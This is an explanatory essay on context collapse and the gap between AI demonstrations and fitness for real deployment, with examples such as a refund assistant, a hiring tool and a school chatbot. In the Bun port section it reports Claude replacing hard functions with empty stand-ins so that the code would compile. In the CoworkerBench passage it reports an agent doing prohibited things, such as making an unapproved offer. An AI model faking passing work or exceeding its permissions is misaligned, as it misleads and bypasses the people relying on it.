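# Context collapse and the gap between AI demonstrations and fitness for a deployment setting

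## What context collapse means and what fitness for a setting requires

Context collapse occurs when a person or system fails to distinguish between settings, roles or audiences, and so wrongly treats what holds in one as if it held in another. The term comes from research on social media. In 2025 and 2026 researchers applied it, in several senses, to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

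The idea is useful to anyone who buys or builds AI. A vendor shows a language model answering patients' questions, screening job applications or dealing with complaints, on tasks and under conditions that the vendor chose. A hospital, an employer or a shop then uses the model in a different deployment setting, which consists of its own users, inputs, rules, workflow and stakes. A buyer who treats the two settings as the same may discover the difference only when the system fails in use.

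### From social media to generative AI

The sociologist Erving Goffman described in the 1950s how people adjust their behaviour to whoever is present. A teacher talks one way to pupils and another way to friends, and this works as long as the groups stay apart. In a 2002 thesis at the MIT Media Lab, danah boyd, a researcher of online life, used the phrase "collapsed contexts" for what happens when such groups mix. boyd drew on Goffman and Joshua Meyrowitz, who had studied how television and radio expose people to several audiences at once.

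Wesch (2009), in *YouTube and You*, gave context collapse its best-known image. Wesch, an anthropologist, spent 18 months making and watching YouTube videos with a team of students, and examined more than 500 personal video diaries addressed to nobody in particular. Many first-time diarists reported sitting in front of the webcam for hours, unable to decide what to say. In a conversation, speakers size up the place and the people and adjust how they speak. A recording might reach anyone, anywhere, at any later date, including the speaker's future self. "The problem is not lack of context," Wesch wrote. "It is context collapse". The diarists had too many possible contexts and no way to separate them.

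Two years later, in *I Tweet Honestly, I Tweet Passionately*, Marwick and boyd applied the term to Twitter after talking to users with different kinds of following. InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records, reproduces their definition: Twitter "flattens multiple audiences into one". They argued that privacy settings do not solve this, because even a private account mixes people the owner would normally meet separately. Users coped by aiming posts at particular audiences and keeping some subjects hidden.

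*Context Collapse* (Moss, Watkins and colleagues, 2026) extended the term to generative AI at work, drawing on interviews with 15 professionals. Developers of these tools store a user's past prompts, uploaded files and details such as time and location, and add some of this material to later requests. According to Moss and colleagues, the tools have few ways to match a stored item to the user's social position it belongs to. For example, a lawyer with two clients may hold similar documents for both. The lawyer has to keep each client's documents separate, but a tool that searches for similar text can easily mix them.

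Moss and colleagues distinguish context collapse, which comes from a missing boundary between situations, from "context rot", in which stored information goes out of date. For example, someone may ask about food allergens because a guest is coming to dinner, and a tool that stores the question may go on treating it as a change in that person's diet. Storing more data does not by itself help with either problem, because the useful item becomes harder to find.

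Engineers and linguists use the word "context" differently, as *Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025), a paper on how language works in use, explains. Engineers mean the text that a model learned from, or its context window, the amount of text it can process at once. Linguists mean the time and place in which someone speaks and the assumptions that the participants share. A larger window lets a model process more text but may add nothing to its context in the linguists' sense. The paper also argues that people and language models can never fully share a context, because their background assumptions are incommensurable. A deployer can test whether an assistant applies a shop's returns policy correctly without settling that question.

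### Narrower senses in research on agents

Context collapse has a separate technical meaning for agents, which are language models that act over many steps, for instance by operating software. Many agents keep written notes on what has worked. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for the loss of detail that can follow when a model rewrites all its notes at every step. Its case study used AppWorld, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) on which agents operate everyday applications. At step 60 the notes were 18,282 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments in which models process text), and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model cut the notes to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% that the agent reached with no notes. Zhang and colleagues propose keeping the notes as separate entries and having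 ordinary program code merge small edits into them.

Other memory systems have related problems. *Semantic Density Does Not Predict Agent-Memory Collapse* (2026) cites experiments in which an agent that kept updating its own memory became less accurate than one without any memory, while the same agent's accuracy held steady when its memory was frozen. In these cases stored information degrades, which is different from confusing two audiences or two settings.

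In *RaMem*, Yang, Kan and colleagues (2026) also study agents' memory, but they use "context collapse" in a sense closer to the social one. They mean that a stored memory has lost the circumstances that would show whether it applies. If a user has revised a plan twice, for example, the agent may hold all three versions as disconnected fragments that are relevant to a question about "the plan", even though only one is valid. Yang and colleagues label each memory with its time, participants and original session, and prioritize memories that match the circumstances of the question. This produced better answers than earlier systems on tests of long-term memory.

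*Two-Faced Social Agents* (2025) uses the term in another sense, for the merging of roles. The experimenters told three models to answer school mathematics problems as people of different social and economic backgrounds. GPT-5 dropped the differences between the roles completely, Gemini 2.5 Flash dropped them partly, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept limited variation. All three expressed distinct preferences in each role when the task was less mentally demanding.

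From here on, "context collapse" has the broad meaning given at the start. It covers the merged audiences of social media, the lawyer's two clients, the memory from the wrong session and the merged roles, but not the shrinking notes that Zhang and colleagues describe. It also covers the mistake people make when they see a system succeed in one setting and conclude that it will succeed in another. What follows is mainly about that mistake.

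### Capability, reliability and fitness

"The AI can do it" may mean three things, each of which needs its own evidence. It may be a claim about capability (the model can do the task), reliability (it does the task every time), or fitness for the setting (using it here serves the purpose).

A single success shows capability in that case, but little more. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, explains that a model produces a range of possible continuations with different probabilities for a given input, and the product picks one. One good answer is therefore a single sample from that range. Lin also distinguishes the model from the deployed system, in which a company adds standing instructions, filters, search tools and connections to other software. Two companies can build very different systems on the same model, so a success with one does not automatically transfer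 to the other.

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework that the US standards institute is now revising, uses an international standard's definition of reliability: the ability to "perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". The last three words tie reliability to a setting. An assistant that is reliable with typed requests in English may be unreliable with photographs of crumpled receipts.

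Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, break the property into four parts, which they take from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

- Consistency is whether the agent behaves the same way when someone repeats the task.
- Robustness is whether it copes with changed wording, changed data formats and faults in its tools.
- Predictability is whether its stated confidence tells users when it is likely to fail.
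- Safety, in their narrow use of the word, is whether its failures stay within tolerable bounds.

Their measure of consistent outcomes shows how much reliability can differ from capability. An agent that succeeds at a task in a share *p* of its runs scores (2*p* − 1)² on that task. An agent that succeeds every time scores 1, and so does one that fails every time, because in both cases the user knows what to expect. An agent that succeeds in four of five runs scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in half its runs scores 0. The claim "It does so every time" therefore requires both a high success rate and a high consistency score.

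Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Accuracy rose a good deal over that period, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Stated confidence came to match actual success more closely and agents broke fewer rules, but consistency stayed low. The study covers two benchmarks, with one set of supporting software for each, so other arrangements might do better. For systems that act on the world or keep a memory, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review, adds that people must be able to recover from the system's errors and keep it under control. It also warns that most failures of such agents are harmless but a few are catastrophic, a difference that doesn't show up in an average.

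A system is fit for a setting if it does the job required there, often enough and safely enough to justify using it. NIST's near equivalent is validation, which means showing with evidence that a system meets the requirements for a "specific intended use". Someone has to state those requirements before anyone can check them, and they depend on who reviews the system's output before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest. It may be a useful assistant to a person who reviews its work, but unacceptable where its output takes effect without review.

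Software offers an example of capability without fitness. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark in which AI models fix real faults in open-source programs and automated tests check whether the fixes work. For *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the evaluation group METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a program, to review 296 fixes written by AI and 47 written by human programmers, without knowing which were which. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, even though all of them had entered the programs years before, so METR adjusted the results for the reviewers' strictness. After that adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI fixes that had passed the tests.

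Some corrections did not solve the problem or broke other code, and in those cases the tests had overstated what the model could do. Others were clear examples of capability without fitness. They fixed the fault, but the maintainer could not use the code as it stood because it was wordy or ignored the project's conventions.

METR does not think the result shows a basic limit on the models. Each model had one attempt, whereas human programmers normally revise their work after comments, and better instructions might have prevented many of the maintainers' objections. The models also date from 2024 and 2025. The study shows how much test scores can differ from maintainers' decisions, but not how much better instructions and a chance to revise would reduce that difference.

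### How capable models are in late 2026

Models in late 2026 are not weak, though it is easy to mistake the gap between demonstration and use for general weakness. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reported that by spring, agents' accuracy on OSWorld, which sets tasks on real computer operating systems, had risen from about 12% to 66.3%, within six percentage points of human performance. It also reported that results on SWE-bench Verified had risen in a year from about 60% of the human baseline to nearly 100%, and that a model had reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

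Those figures are already out of date. By December 2026 the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades.

This kind of strength is uneven, however. Stanford HAI noted that the best model on a clock-reading test read analogue clocks correctly 50.1% of the time, against 90.1% for people. Newer models may well have closed that gap, but it shows why success at a hard task is poor evidence of success at an easier task of a different kind. Benchmark scores can also be too high or too low. A model trained on the questions will score too high, and a model can lose marks for a correct answer if the question is faulty. Stanford HAI cites a review that found 42% of the questions in one widely used set of mathematics problems invalid.

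A capable model may also lack facts about the setting. Being good at mathematics, for example, won't help it learn that a shop's managers waive the 30-day limit for goods that arrived late.

### A retailer's refund assistant

An invented retailer will serve as the running example. It receives 10,000 refund requests a month, and a vendor has offered it an assistant, built on a language model, to handle them. The requests fall into three groups:

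| Kind of request | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | 70% | A customer returns an unused item in time, with a receipt |
| Exception to policy | 20% | The time limit has passed, but the parcel arrived late |
| Dispute | 10% | The courier recorded a delivery that the customer denies receiving |

The vendor has shown the assistant at work on eight requests. All eight were routine, and it handled all eight correctly.

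The retailer has good evidence of the assistant's capability on routine requests. It has very little evidence of reliability, since the eight successes don't show whether the assistant would succeed on a second run of the same request or when a customer words it differently. It has no evidence on exceptions or disputes. Concluding from the eight cases that the assistant can take over the refund desk would be context collapse in the broad sense, because it would treat one kind of request as representative of all three.

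The assistant may still prove fit for all or part of the work, depending partly on how the retailer means to use it. If a clerk approves each refund, the clerk can catch a wrong decision before any money is paid. If the assistant pays refunds itself, the retailer loses money on every refund wrongly paid, and the customer loses money on every one wrongly refused.

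## Reading a demonstration: what it shows and what it leaves out

The vendor's eight refunds show that the assistant can handle a routine request, but not how often it would succeed or how much help it would need. Even in the case most favourable to the vendor, where it picked eight routine requests at random, gave the assistant one attempt at each and helped with none, eight successes are too few to estimate the success rate precisely.

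### What eight successes in a row prove

If the assistant handles a share *p* of routine requests correctly, the chance that it handles eight in a row correctly is *p*^8. That chance is 5% when *p* = 0.05^(1/8), or about 69%, which is the lowest success rate reasonably consistent with the result. Statisticians call this a one-sided 95% bound. At that rate, the assistant would make about 2,200 mistakes a month on the retailer's 7,000 routine requests.

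Medical researchers face the same problem when they give a new treatment to a few patients and none has a particular side effect. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, show that the true rate of the side effect could still be as high as 1 − α^(1/*n*), where *n* is the number of patients and α is the accepted risk of error (5% in the refund example). They warn against calling a treatment harmless on such evidence. They also argue a pilot study can accept a larger risk of error, because its result leads only to more research. If the retailer likewise set α at 25%, eight successes would put the success rate above 84%, which may be enough to justify a proper test, though not a purchase.

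The error bar that AI developers usually report doesn't help here. Its width depends on the standard error, √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*), where *p̂* is the observed success rate. After eight successes in eight trials, *p̂* is 1, so the error bar has zero width, as if the result were certain. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian interval for small tests instead. For eight out of eight, the lower bounds of these 95% intervals are 68% and 66%, respectively.

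The same formula shows how many trials in a row must succeed before a buyer can rule out a given failure rate with 95% confidence:

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A test that allows one failure needs 473 trials to show that the failure rate is below 1%, compared with 299 for a test that allows none. These figures apply only to requests like those tested, so after 299 perfect routine refunds, the retailer would not know how often the system fails on disputes.

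Small numbers are just as misleading when a system fails. A system that fails five times in five attempts could still have a true success rate of up to 45%. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026), a paper on training agents, reports two training methods that each scored 0 out of 5 in a single run. When the paper's most distinctive positive finding later failed to replicate, the experimenters concluded that those zeros were also too weak to count as evidence. A manager who writes off a model after seeing it fail twice is likewise relying on too little evidence.

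### Choosing what the audience sees

Vendors rarely pick tasks at random. They may choose tasks they know the system can do, or run the system on each task several times and show the best attempt. The table gives the chance of a perfect demonstration on eight tasks, with and without retries.

| True success rate | One attempt at each task | Best of five attempts at each task |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% | 78% |
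| 70% | 6% | 98% |
| 90% | 43% | over 99.9% |

If a demonstration consists of eight tasks with one attempt at each, a system that succeeds 90% of the time is 110 times as likely to complete all eight as a system that succeeds half the time. If each task can be attempted five times and only a success needs to be shown, the weaker system has a 96.9% chance of completing each task and about a 78% chance of completing all eight. The stronger system is then only 1.3 times as likely to give a perfect demonstration, so seeing one barely helps a buyer tell a good system from a poor one.

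Choosing among tasks has a similar effect. If the vendor tries 20 requests on a system that succeeds half the time, there is an 87% chance that at least eight will work, and the vendor can show only those eight.

The table assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. Retries would not help an assistant that always fails on the same requests, but current agents' results vary a good deal from run to run. *CoworkerBench* (2026) tests agents on everyday work in a simulated organisation. On 94 tasks that the best agent attempted three times, it succeeded at least once on 84% and every time on only 50%. In half of the tasks with mixed results, the agent did something the task prohibited in a failing run, such as making an advertiser an unapproved offer, which a recording of its best run would not show.

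Research agents provide a more extreme case. In *ResearchGym* (2026), an agent working on real AI research problems did better than the method it started from in only 1 of 15 runs. Someone watching a genuine recording of that run would have had no way of knowing about the other 14. Newer models may well do better, but a viewer would still need to know the number of runs.

Showing only selected outputs in a demonstration is harmless if the user will be selecting too. Lin describes how Bennett Miller generated more than 100,000 images with DALL·E for an exhibition and showed about 20. Miller needed only a few good pictures and could recognise them. The retailer cannot select in this way, because every refund request needs a decision.

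### Help that the audience does not see

A vendor can also help the system during the runs it shows. The vendor may have rehearsed the prompts at length, whereas customers will write whatever occurs to them. An expert at the keyboard may notice a wrong answer and rephrase the question, or quietly correct a detail afterwards. If the retailer's clerks cannot do the same, the demonstration has tested the assistant with expert help that the retailer will not have.

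People sometimes do most of the work attributed to an AI system. Presto Automation sold a voice system for taking drive-through restaurant orders, and told investors that more than 95% of orders needed no intervention. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), that figure counted only intervention by restaurant staff. In the first version built on Presto's own technology, off-site workers in countries such as the Philippines and India entered every order. In a more advanced version, which Presto began piloting in June 2023, they entered about 70%. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings.

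A service with hidden workers may still suit a restaurant. But its cost and speed depend on those workers, and a buyer who doesn't know about them will credit their accuracy to the software.

### Google's Gemini video

On 6 December 2023, Google introduced its Gemini model with a video in which the model appeared to watch a person's drawings and gestures and talk about them live. Robison (2023), in *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*, relates Bloomberg's finding that Google made the video from still frames and typed prompts.

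Google had published many of the details itself in *How it's Made* (Chen, 2023), a post on its developer blog that gave examples of the prompts. When Gemini received only a photograph of a fist, it described a person knocking on a door. It identified rock, paper, scissors after Chen put three photographs together and added "Hint: it's a game". For a trick with a ball and three cups, Chen first defined a notation for the ball's position and gave two worked examples. Chen also wrote that Gemini would not always get the trick right.

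The video itself disclosed much less. According to the law firm Kelley Drye, it opened with a notice that Google had shortened the sequences. Another note, behind a "more" button in the description below the video, said that Google had cut the delays and trimmed the model's answers.

Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice president, responded to the criticism by saying that all the prompts and responses were real. That is consistent with everything Chen described, but a buyer can't tell from it whether the model could follow live speech and video at the pace shown. An American advertising watchdog opened an inquiry into that question. According to BBB National Programs' *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video* (2024), Google agreed to stop showing the video in search results, and the watchdog did not rule on the claims. The episode is three years old and doesn't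 show what Google's models can do now.

### The port of Bun to Rust

A result can depend heavily on its conditions and still be real and large. In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used AI to translate Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The original had 535,496 lines of code. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the translation took 11 days and cost about $165,000 at list prices, and estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

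Sumner has a stake in the port's success because Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, who used a pre-release version of the company's model Claude Fable 5. But outside evidence indicates that the port is in use. Willison (2026) inspected an installed copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and found the new Bun version number and the names of 563 Rust files.

Sumner first talked with Claude for three hours, which produced a written guide to translating Zig into Rust, and then tried the method on 3 of the 1,448 files. At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy wrote each piece of code, two others looked for faults in it, and another applied the corrections. The copies then worked through about 16,000 compiler errors and a long list of failing tests, until Bun's whole test suite passed on six platforms.

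The project had several false starts. Within the first two minutes of the full run, copies of Claude were interfering with one another's files. Later, when Sumner asked for code that would compile, Claude replaced some difficult functions with empty stand-ins. Sumner watched the work for most of the 11 days and changed the instructions when such problems arose.

Gergely's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* lists what another organisation would need to repeat the rewrite: a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely good test suite, and a willingness to spend a lot without knowing how well it will work. Bun's tests make more than a million separate checks, and they are written in a third language, so they worked on the new version without translation. A company with an old program and few tests would have to write the tests first, which could be a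 larger job than the rewrite itself.

Andrew Kelley, who created Zig and is in open dispute with Sumner, questions even Bun's tests in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026). Kelley asks why tests that let so many bugs through in the Zig version should be trusted to catch the bugs in a million new lines. The objection has some force, because the new version passed every test and Sumner still reports 19 known faults that the port introduced, all since fixed. But Sumner also read much of the code beside the original, the team ran 11 rounds of AI security review after merging it, and the new version fixes 128 bugs that were present in the last Zig release. All this is good evidence that the port succeeded, with some repairs afterwards.

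The port also had to succeed only once, while a refund assistant has to succeed thousands of times a month. Claude could fail a test many times and lose only time and money, because Sumner released nothing until the tests passed. The retailer has no tests that can tell a right decision from a wrong one, and if the assistant pays refunds itself, its mistakes take effect at once. The Bun port is therefore weak evidence about the refund desk, though it is strong evidence of what a model can do with such tests and an expert in charge.

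### Questions for whoever gives the demonstration

The number of attempts matters most. Suppose the vendor admits to having tried 12 routine requests and shown the eight that worked. The observed success rate falls from 100% to 67%, and the lowest rate that remains reasonably possible falls from 69% to 39%. A buyer can ask:

- How many tasks did you try, how many times did you try each one, and can we see the failures?
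- Who chose the tasks, and had you tested the system on them before?
- What exactly did the system receive, including instructions, worked examples, documents and tools?
- What did you cut from the recording or speed up?
- Which people took part, on site or elsewhere, and what did they correct?
- How did you decide that a result was right, and could we run the same check ourselves?
- What did it cost, counting failed attempts and the time of the people supervising?
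- Is this the version we would get? (When Google published its video, its most capable Gemini model was not yet on release.)
- Will you run it now, once each, on requests that we have brought? If the assistant handled 29 randomly chosen routine requests without a mistake, the retailer could put its failure rate on such requests below 10% with 95% confidence.

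## Describing the setting before testing

A retailer that brings its own refund requests to a demonstration has to decide which ones to bring and what counts as handling them well. Both decisions depend on facts the vendor can't see, such as how managers treat late parcels and how long clerks have to check the assistant's work. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) describes a procedure, called context specification, for collecting such facts before testing. It produces a context brief, a written description of the setting, what matters in it and what evidence a decision to deploy will require.

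### First-order and second-order effects

*Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) sorts the effects of AI into three orders. First-order effects are a system's immediate outputs, such as an accurate or offensive answer. Second-order effects are the longer-term results of people using the system, such as changes in their behaviour or jobs. Third-order effects are broader changes in society. A benchmark scores outputs that nobody acts on, so it can measure only first-order effects. The argument for describing the setting before testing starts from this limit.

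On the refund desk, a correct draft decision is a first-order effect. Clerks who stop reading the drafts after a month of correct ones are a second-order effect, which the retailer could miss even after testing the assistant on thousands of requests. Schwartz and colleagues therefore want evaluators to observe people using a system over several sessions and record what they do with its answers. Before that, the evaluators and the people concerned have to agree on the problem and on how the system would solve it.

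Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, point out that even a correct output can create work because someone may still have to check or rework it, which can turn an expected saving into a burden. They cite a field study in which employees who used generative AI juggled more tasks and had more fragmented days, although their employers might have expected it to free up time.

### From concerns to constructs and indicators

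Holmes and colleagues want three groups to take part: people who make or influence the decision to deploy, people who will use the findings or feel their effects, and people whom the choice of criteria could help or harm. The groups overlap, and at the retailer they would include the operations manager, the clerks and the customers.

The team running the process asks them how the system could change existing work, which roles it would affect, what could go wrong and who is currently responsible for mistakes. It can use interviews, workshops, surveys or written exercises, and it also reads policies, process maps and incident logs. A language model can summarise the documents and suggest topics. But documents rarely describe time pressure, incentives and informal workarounds, so the team usually has to ask people about those directly. For example, the retailer's habit of waiving the 30-day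 limit for late parcels is unwritten.

Next, the team groups and filters the answers and turns the important ones into constructs. A construct is the property that evaluators want to measure, as distinct from the score a test produces. Each construct needs a neutral definition that is precise enough for different people to read it the same way. The team then lists candidate indicators, which are things someone could observe or count to learn about the construct.

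The finished brief contains this chain from concern to construct to indicator, along with:

- the people involved and their roles
- the intended uses of the system and other likely ones
- constraints and habits in the workplace
- the decisions ahead, such as whether to go on after a pilot
- the ways in which the system's output could change what people do
- what nobody knows yet, and where to look for the answer

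### The rail operator's hiring tool

Holmes and colleagues illustrate the process with an invented case. A publicly owned rail operator with 1,000 employees hires operations controllers across 20 regions. The jobs are critical to safety, there are many applicants, and recruiters have little time. The operator is considering a tool that ranks applicants and predicts how well each would perform. A chatbot lets recruiters ask questions about the candidates.

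The team maps the hiring process, works out where the tool would fit, and interviews recruiters, hiring managers and senior leaders. It uses a language model to find the relevant policies and regulations. Selected recruiters also try a mock-up with scores and chatbot answers. They can accept the tool's ranking, override it or refer a case upwards, and the team notes that they are starting to trust the top-ranked candidates by default.

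The most useful part of the resulting brief concerns what Holmes and colleagues call linking mechanisms. A linking mechanism is a path from the system's behaviour, through people's use of it, to an outcome. The brief has three:

- Recruiters who are short of time rely too much on the ranking.
- The chatbot's summary fixes their view of a candidate.
- The ranking rewards skills other than managing disruption, which controllers need.

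The operator would miss the first two if it tested only the ranking's accuracy. Suppose the ranking is right about most applicants, but a busy recruiter opens only the first 20 applications. The recruiter will never see a strong candidate whom the tool wrongly ranks 40th, whereas a recruiter with more time might have found the mistake.

The brief also lists open questions: how often recruiters override the ranking and in which direction, whether they read the chatbot's summary before or after the application, and whether anyone records the overrides. The last question is the most urgent, because an operator that keeps no record of overrides will have to start keeping one before a trial can measure their frequency and direction.

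The example is less convincing about consultation. The four concerns supposedly raised by the operator's staff are rework, over-reliance, liability, and who benefits. Schwartz and Waters list the same four, almost word for word, as questions that leaders of any organisation might ask, and none is specific to railways. The example shows what a brief looks like, but not what the operator would have learned by talking to its own controllers.

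### What to test on outputs and what to observe in the setting

For each construct, the team has to decide where the evidence can come from. Some questions need only the system's outputs, so evaluators can answer them on a computer ("in silico"). For example, the rail operator could check whether the chatbot's summaries leave out important facts. Other questions need observation in the workplace ("in situ"). Over-reliance under time pressure is one example, because it occurs only when busy people use the tool.

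A pilot at NIST gives some idea of how much results can differ between the two kinds of test. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues describe the pilot in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*. Five organisations submitted seven applications. In one kind of test, NIST sent each application a fixed list of prompts. In another, people used it for their own goals, such as planning a meal around their diet. Annotators then answered questions about the conversations, and NIST converted their answers to scores from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning more risk. NIST (2025) published scores for three applications. The table gives averages over the five questions that annotators answered for both kinds of test.

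| Application | Fixed prompts | People using it |
|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| Guide to TV series without spoilers | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Meal planner | 6.3 | 2.8 |

The fixed prompts made two applications look better than they were in use, and one look much worse. There were only three prompts for the TV guide and eight for the meal planner, so the size of the differences means little. One of the eight was a request for hamburgers and hot dogs, "the more raw, the better", which few home cooks are likely to ask for. Someone who writes test prompts without knowing how people will use a system can evidently make it look better or worse than it is. The human testers were following NIST's instructions, so their results may also differ from those of ordinary users.

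### One concern, from complaint to threshold

The five steps below trace the concern about rework to a decision on the refund desk, in the version where a clerk approves each refund. The first two steps come from the rail example. The other three are additions, because Holmes and colleagues stop at constructs in their table and leave thresholds to later work.

| Step | Content | Origin |
|---|---|---|
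| Complaint | Is the tool creating rework for staff or saving time? | Holmes and colleagues |
| Construct | Productivity | Holmes and colleagues |
| Definition | Staff time per request, from its arrival until the customer has no further complaint | Added |
| Indicator | Average minutes spent on checking, correcting and later complaints, for each kind of request | Added |
| Threshold | Use the assistant for a kind of request only if the average is at most 4.5 minutes | Added |

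Suppose a clerk working alone takes six minutes on each request. The retailer wants to save at least a quarter of that time to justify the assistant's price, so the threshold is 4.5 minutes per request. With the assistant, the clerk spends two minutes checking each draft decision. Clerks notice three-quarters of the wrong drafts and redo them in six minutes each. Every wrong draft they miss leads to a complaint that takes 30 minutes to settle.

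A wrong draft therefore adds 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 30 = 12 minutes on average. If a share *e* of drafts is wrong, each request takes 2 + 12*e* minutes. With invented error rates, the results are:

| Kind of request | Wrong drafts | Minutes per request | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 5% | 2.6 | Go |
| Exception to policy | 40% | 6.8 | No-go |
| Dispute | 60% | 9.2 | No-go |
| All requests together | 17.5% | 4.1 | |

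The overall average of 4.1 minutes would pass, even though three requests in ten would take longer than they do now. If the retailer used the assistant only for routine requests, the average would fall to 3.6 minutes, assuming that sorting the requests takes no time.

The definition matters because time at the desk can fall while total staff time rises. Suppose clerks come to trust the assistant and notice only a quarter of the wrong drafts. If the retailer uses it for all requests, the time clerks spend at the desk falls from 2.8 to 2.3 minutes per request, because they correct less. Total staff time, including complaints, rises from 4.1 to 6.2 minutes, which is worse than having no assistant. A manager who measured only time at the desk would think things were improving. Waters warns in *Measuring with Proxies and Scenarios in AI Evaluation* that people who measure a badly chosen stand-in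 for what they care about can end up optimising for the wrong outcome.

### The place of the brief in CIRCLE

Someone still has to turn the brief into a test. *CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2026) makes context specification the first of six stages, each producing a document that the next stage uses. Its example is a school worried about teachers and pupils relying on a chatbot instead of their own judgement.

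| Stage | Document | In the school |
|---|---|---|
| Contextualize | Context brief | Name and define the worry about over-reliance |
| Identify | Evaluation design plan | Choose behaviour to observe, such as changes in how teachers review material |
| Represent | Evaluation execution plan | Run trials with teachers from different schools and with different experience of AI |
| Compare | Findings synthesis report | Work out how often teachers check quizzes that the chatbot wrote |
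| Learn | Stakeholder insights brief | Discuss the results with staff in plain language |
| Extend | Continuous monitoring plan | Watch for changes in use and in learning, and revise the brief |

The chain of documents lets a head teacher trace any number in the findings back to the worry that prompted it. It also gives evaluators a reason to recruit people who don't use AI, since a chatbot can affect them too and a trial with only willing users would miss those effects.

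### Why the model's developer cannot do this for everyone

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) explains why the company that built a general-purpose model can't describe and test every setting itself, even though doing this once would be cheaper. By contrast, the developer of a system with a single task, such as predicting whether borrowers will repay, knows what a correct answer is and what inputs to expect, so it can hold back some past cases and check the system's predictions against what happened.

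A general-purpose model has no such task. Its developer can test broad abilities such as reasoning, but these are often only loosely related to success in a particular job. Customers build different systems on the same model, and many use it in ways the developer could not have foreseen. Users and workplace rules also differ. Tests of the model alone leave out these differences, an error that Wang and colleagues call the "framing trap".

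OpenAI, which sells such models, agrees in *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025) that its own tests cannot capture everything that matters in a specific business's workflow. It advises customers to form a small team of technical staff and people who know the work, map each decision the system will face, and read 50 to 100 early outputs to find out how it fails. This advice suits OpenAI because the customer pays for the work. Wang and colleagues argue that developers still bear some responsibility for downstream harm because they control the model and have great market power.

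A more ambitious approach might reduce how much each customer has to test. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) rates tasks by the abilities they demand and models by the abilities they have, then predicts which new tasks a model will complete. It tested this method on 15 models and 63 tasks and found that it predicted success better than the alternatives, especially on unfamiliar tasks. AlphaGalileo's press release *ADeLe predicts the success of AI* reports an accuracy of around 90%. That figure is hard to interpret without the models' success rate, because always predicting success would be 90% accurate for a model that succeeds on 90% of tasks.

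If the method holds up, the retailer could use it to rule out unsuitable models before testing any. The retailer would still need a brief to know which tasks its refund desk involves. The predictions also concern first-order effects, so they would not cover whether the clerks will keep reading the drafts.

### Cost, consultation and evidence

Context specification takes time. In *CIRCLE*, Schwartz and colleagues concede that their process is slower and more expensive than running automated tests, and that many teams may be unable to sustain it alone, so they propose sharing the work. Schwartz and Waters describe a forum at Virginia State University that plans to test commercial systems with large panels of recruited users, so that each organisation does not have to build its own facilities. Shared testing can replace only part of the local work, however, because a panel member at home will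 not know about the retailer's late parcels.

A small organisation can match its effort to the risk. The refund desk might need only a few conversations with clerks and two pages of notes, whereas the rail operator needs more because it is filling posts on which safety depends. Waters recommends starting with controlled tests and moving on to realistic ones, which avoids spending money on realistic tests for systems that fail the controlled ones.

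Another complaint is that the brief takes a lot of effort and yields no metric. Holmes and colleagues accept this, and say that the brief establishes what the metrics must address. The refund example supports them, since the obvious metric, time at the desk, would have misled the manager. Still, a brief that never leads to a threshold cannot stop a bad deployment, and it may become paperwork. The same risk applies to NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft method for building tests from an organisation's own objectives. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, cautions that completing such a process is different from understanding the evaluation. Writing down the threshold before the test begins offers some protection.

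The result also depends on whom the team consults. Managers may care most about savings and clerks about their jobs, and office politics can limit what either group will say on the record. In the rail example, Holmes and colleagues count job candidates among the people affected, but the team interviews none of them, and the sample brief leaves them out of its list of stakeholders. A written brief at least makes such an omission visible, so a works council or a regulator can object to it.

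The most serious weakness is the lack of evidence that any of this leads to better decisions. The rail operator is hypothetical and the school is an illustration, so neither can show that a context brief predicted how a deployment turned out. Holmes and colleagues call for trials in real organisations. Most of the case also comes from one circle of researchers. Schwartz is an author of all four works that set out the approach and helped plan the NIST pilot. OpenAI recommends similar first steps, but it too says definitive processes have yet to emerge.

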